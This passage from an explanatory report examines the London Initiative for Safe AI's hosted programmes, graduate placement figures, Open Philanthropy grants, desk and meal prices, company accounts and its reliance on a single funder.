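ARENA listed PIBBSS among the programmes at LISA when it was recruiting for ARENA 5.0, and LISA named Catalyze Impact as another in its early 2025 advertisement for a chief executive, but neither source describes what their participants did there. Catalyze addressed the shortage of jobs most directly, since the new organisations it helps start can create some. MATS, another LISA programme, counts Catalyze itself among the organisations that its former fellows helped to found.

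### How many graduates went into AI safety?

LASR Labs says that 90% of its former participants have gone on to work in AI safety or security, and MATS says the same of 80% of those who finished before 2025. Neither figure is specific to LISA's 2025 participants, because LASR's includes earlier cohorts, and MATS's excludes everyone who finished in 2025 and includes many people who never worked in London.

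The figures also overlap, so adding them together would exaggerate the number of new researchers. Someone could take ARENA in the spring, join LASR in the summer and become a MATS fellow the following year, and all three programmes could count the same job as a success. Counting the people who entered the field through LISA would require following individuals from one programme to the next, and no published source does this.

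## Who paid for LISA, and how secure was its funding?

LISA got its money from grants and from charging people to use its office. The only grants of known size came from Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It gave LISA four grants totalling about $3.44 million at the exchange rates it used.

| Award date | Amount | In dollars | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
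| Unconfirmed | $237,000 | $237,000 | General support |
| Unconfirmed | £640,000 over two years | $821,248 | A shared office in London |
| July 2024 | £563,600 | $739,105 | General support |
| March 2025 | £1,268,000 | $1,647,005 | General support |

Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) gives the details of the March 2025 grant, which was 2.25 times the size of the previous one and makes up nearly half of the total. Good Ventures' *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2024) lists the July 2024 grant. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has supplied most of the money that Open Philanthropy gives away.

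Open Philanthropy's descriptions of the $237,000 grant and the office grant are undated. Good Ventures mentions earlier support in November 2023, which was presumably one or both of these grants. If the office grant began then, LISA could have drawn on it until about November 2025, alongside the new general support.

### How long the 2025 grant could last

A general support grant can pay for any of a charity's work, including rent, salaries, events and cheaper desks for people with little money. LISA could also keep some of it in reserve. The £640,000 was for the office alone, but this limited LISA less than it might have because the office was its main project.

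Open Philanthropy did not publish how long its March 2025 grant was meant to last. The grant would provide about £106,000 a month if LISA spent it over one year, or £53,000 a month over two.

The gap between grants gives another rough estimate of how long the money would last. Open Philanthropy made the 2025 grant eight months after the previous one. If LISA had used up the £563,600 by then, it was spending about £70,000 of grant money a month, and at that rate the new grant would last 18 months, until around September 2026. But the two grants may have overlapped, and LISA may have planned to spend more once it had a chief executive.

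LISA's own budget shows more clearly what the money could buy. In its Manifund appeal, from around 2024, LISA set out three versions of its plans for a year. The table converts the amounts at LISA's rate of $1.27 to the pound.

| Version | What it would pay for | Yearly cost | How long £1,268,000 would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Staff wages and minimal running costs for an office with room for 120 researchers | $1.22 million (£961,000) | 16 months |
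| Core | The basic version, plus subsidised space for individuals and new organisations | $2.28 million (£1.8 million) | 8 months |
| Core and fellowships | The core version, plus ten LISA Research Fellows | $3.74 million (£2.9 million) | 5 months |

LISA wanted the most expensive version of its plan, but the March 2025 grant, its largest by far, would have covered less than half a year of it. This may be why no LISA fellowship has been confirmed. LISA estimated that fellowships would cost about $100,000 each, or $1 million for ten, but adding them raised the budget by $1.46 million. LISA did not explain the difference in its appeal.

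These were plans, and LISA's actual costs in 2025 may have been quite different. The office was still open and busy when ARENA ran there in May and June 2026, more than a year after the grant, so LISA had either made the money last or found more. There is no record of a later grant from Open Philanthropy.

### What LISA charged

LISA adjusted its rates to residents' circumstances, but it also had standard prices. In August 2025, according to LISA's *Hot desk*, they were:

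| Service | Short use | Week | Month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot desk (any free desk) | £30 a day | £120 | £450 |
| Private office or dedicated area | Not offered | Not offered | £648 |
| Lunch and dinner on weekdays | £8.50 a meal | £85 | £340 |

The prices include VAT, the UK sales tax, and are presumably per person. A month at a hot desk cost the same as 15 single days, so anyone who came four or five days a week saved money by paying monthly. Meals had no monthly discount. LISA recommended the dedicated space for organisations and programmes, and encouraged programmes to buy its catering so that their participants would eat with everyone else.

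At these prices, BlueDot Impact would have paid about £31,000 a year for dedicated space for its four staff. ARENA, whose September 2025 course had 27 participants, would have paid about £17,500 for a month's space and another £9,200 for meals. No source shows what either actually paid. Apollo Research had many more staff and could have been a much bigger customer, but it had its own office in the building by autumn 2025 and may have rented it directly from the landlord.

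LISA became a little more cautious about discounts. In 2024 Fox and colleagues wrote that they never wanted money to be a barrier to leading AI safety research, and invited people who could not pay to get in touch. In its 2025 price list, LISA still invited people in financial difficulty to ask for help, but said only that it "may be able to" offer a lower rate. The list does not include the free short visits LISA used to offer, although it may have continued to arrange them privately.

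### Could fees have paid for the office?

Desk fees probably could not cover LISA's budget, even with every desk full. After VAT at the standard 20%, LISA would keep £540 of the £648 monthly price. Its basic budget is about £667 a month for each of 120 researchers, so full-price fees would cover roughly four-fifths of it. The core budget is £1,247 a month per researcher, and the same fees would cover 43% of that.

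The real share was almost certainly lower. Hot desks brought in less than dedicated space, some desks would have been empty between programmes, and LISA had always intended to give discounts. The core version of the budget included about £835,000 a year for subsidised space, which suggests LISA expected many users to pay well below cost.

Higher fees would have made LISA's funding more secure, but they would have favoured tenants who already had money over the independent researchers and new organisations it most wanted to help. A reasonable compromise would be to charge well-funded organisations the full cost and use grants to subsidise everyone else. LISA's rates varied, so it may have partly done this, but it did not publish what each tenant paid.

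### Other donors

LISA said that Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants, a smaller funder, paid for its first six months, but it did not say how much Lightspeed gave. It was also seeking money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another supporter of AI safety work. There is no confirmation that this fund gave LISA anything or that the Manifund appeal raised any money.

LISA's advertisement for a new chief executive shows that it wanted to rely less on its existing donors. Finding more donors was to be one of the chief executive's duties, and candidates would ideally have raised money from government schemes or from organisations such as Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy, Founders Pledge or the Foresight Institute. LISA might apply to these funders, but the advertisement is not evidence that any of them except Open Philanthropy had already supported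 it.

### What the accounts show

LISA's first accounts cover the period from the company's formation in June 2023 to 30 June 2024. According to Endole, LISA had total assets of about £517,000 and liabilities of £214,000 at the end of that period, leaving net assets of about £303,000.

Only £26,000 of this was cash in the bank, enough for about ten days of the basic budget. Endole does not break down the other £491,000, which could have been grant money not yet received, a deposit on the office, prepaid rent or furniture. A grant due the following week is nearly as good as cash, but a charity cannot pay its staff with a deposit or furniture, so the £303,000 cannot be assumed to be savings.

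The low cash figure is a poor guide to LISA's finances in 2025. Open Philanthropy awarded LISA £563,600, nearly twice its net assets, in the month after the accounts closed, and LISA may well have known that the money was coming. The much larger grant followed in March 2025. Between the two grants, LISA also settled at Old Street, where its rent and other costs may have been different.

The accounts for the year to 30 June 2025 would be far more useful, because both of those grants were awarded in that year. They totalled £1,831,600, although LISA may not have received or spent all of the money by the end of the year. The accounts were due at Companies House by 31 March 2026, but no available source includes them, so LISA's income, spending, staff numbers and reserves for the year are unknown.

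The Charity Commission's entry for LISA had no financial history in September 2025, which is normal for a charity registered that January. A copy of the Commission's data from June 2026 also has no income or spending for LISA, but such copies can be incomplete, so this does not prove that LISA filed late. Charity accounts normally separate donations from income earned by providing services, so LISA's accounts should show how much of its income came from fees once they are available.

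### The risk of relying on Open Philanthropy

The share of LISA's income that came from Open Philanthropy can't be calculated without a figure for fees, but it was clearly large. To replace even £53,000 a month, LISA would have needed about 98 more people paying full price for dedicated space, in an office it had planned for 120.

Fee income was also less independent than it appears, because Open Philanthropy funded many of the organisations and programmes that used LISA. It gave ARENA £245,895 in July 2024, according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024), and £845,790 in January 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025). Open Philanthropy also provided BlueDot Impact's $25 million. LASR Labs had its own grant and was one of several projects covered by an undated grant of £1,256,600 in Open Philanthropy's *Arcadia Impact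 EA and AI Group Support in London*. When any of these groups paid LISA for desks, some of the money probably came originally from Open Philanthropy.

If Open Philanthropy stopped funding the training of AI safety researchers, or chose to fund it outside London, LISA could lose its grant and several of its customers at about the same time. The Arcadia grant also paid for Arcadia's own office, so Open Philanthropy was supporting two shared offices in London. They served different people, but a funder looking for savings might ask whether both were needed.

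These connections gave LISA some protection too. Open Philanthropy had spent a lot on programmes that relied on the office, and closing the office would have made those grants less effective. If Open Philanthropy had cut only LISA's grant, the programmes could have used part of their own funding to pay higher fees. The record up to March 2025 is also encouraging. Open Philanthropy had renewed its funding and more than doubled its general support grant, with few restrictions on how LISA spent it.

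Open Philanthropy was not short of money. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the funder, by then called Coefficient Giving, gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 through 226 grants, an average of nearly $1.8 million. LISA's 2025 grant was about average in size and made up 0.4% of the total. The bulletin forecast $1 billion for 2026. The danger for LISA was that its funder would change priorities, which funders can do quickly even while their budgets are growing.

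Finding a replacement in 2025 would have been hard. Longview Philanthropy, one of the funders in LISA's advertisement, gave about $60 million to AI safety that year, less than a sixth as much as Coefficient Giving. The prospects for 2026 were better, as Longview was expected to give $350 million and the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025, was expected to give $250 million. LISA would have to consider carefully whether to accept money from the OpenAI Foundation, because it is connected to OpenAI, whose models Apollo Research tests from the same building as LISA. Longview would be a more comfortable choice. A Longview grant even half the size of Open Philanthropy's would give LISA several months to adjust if its main funder withdrew.
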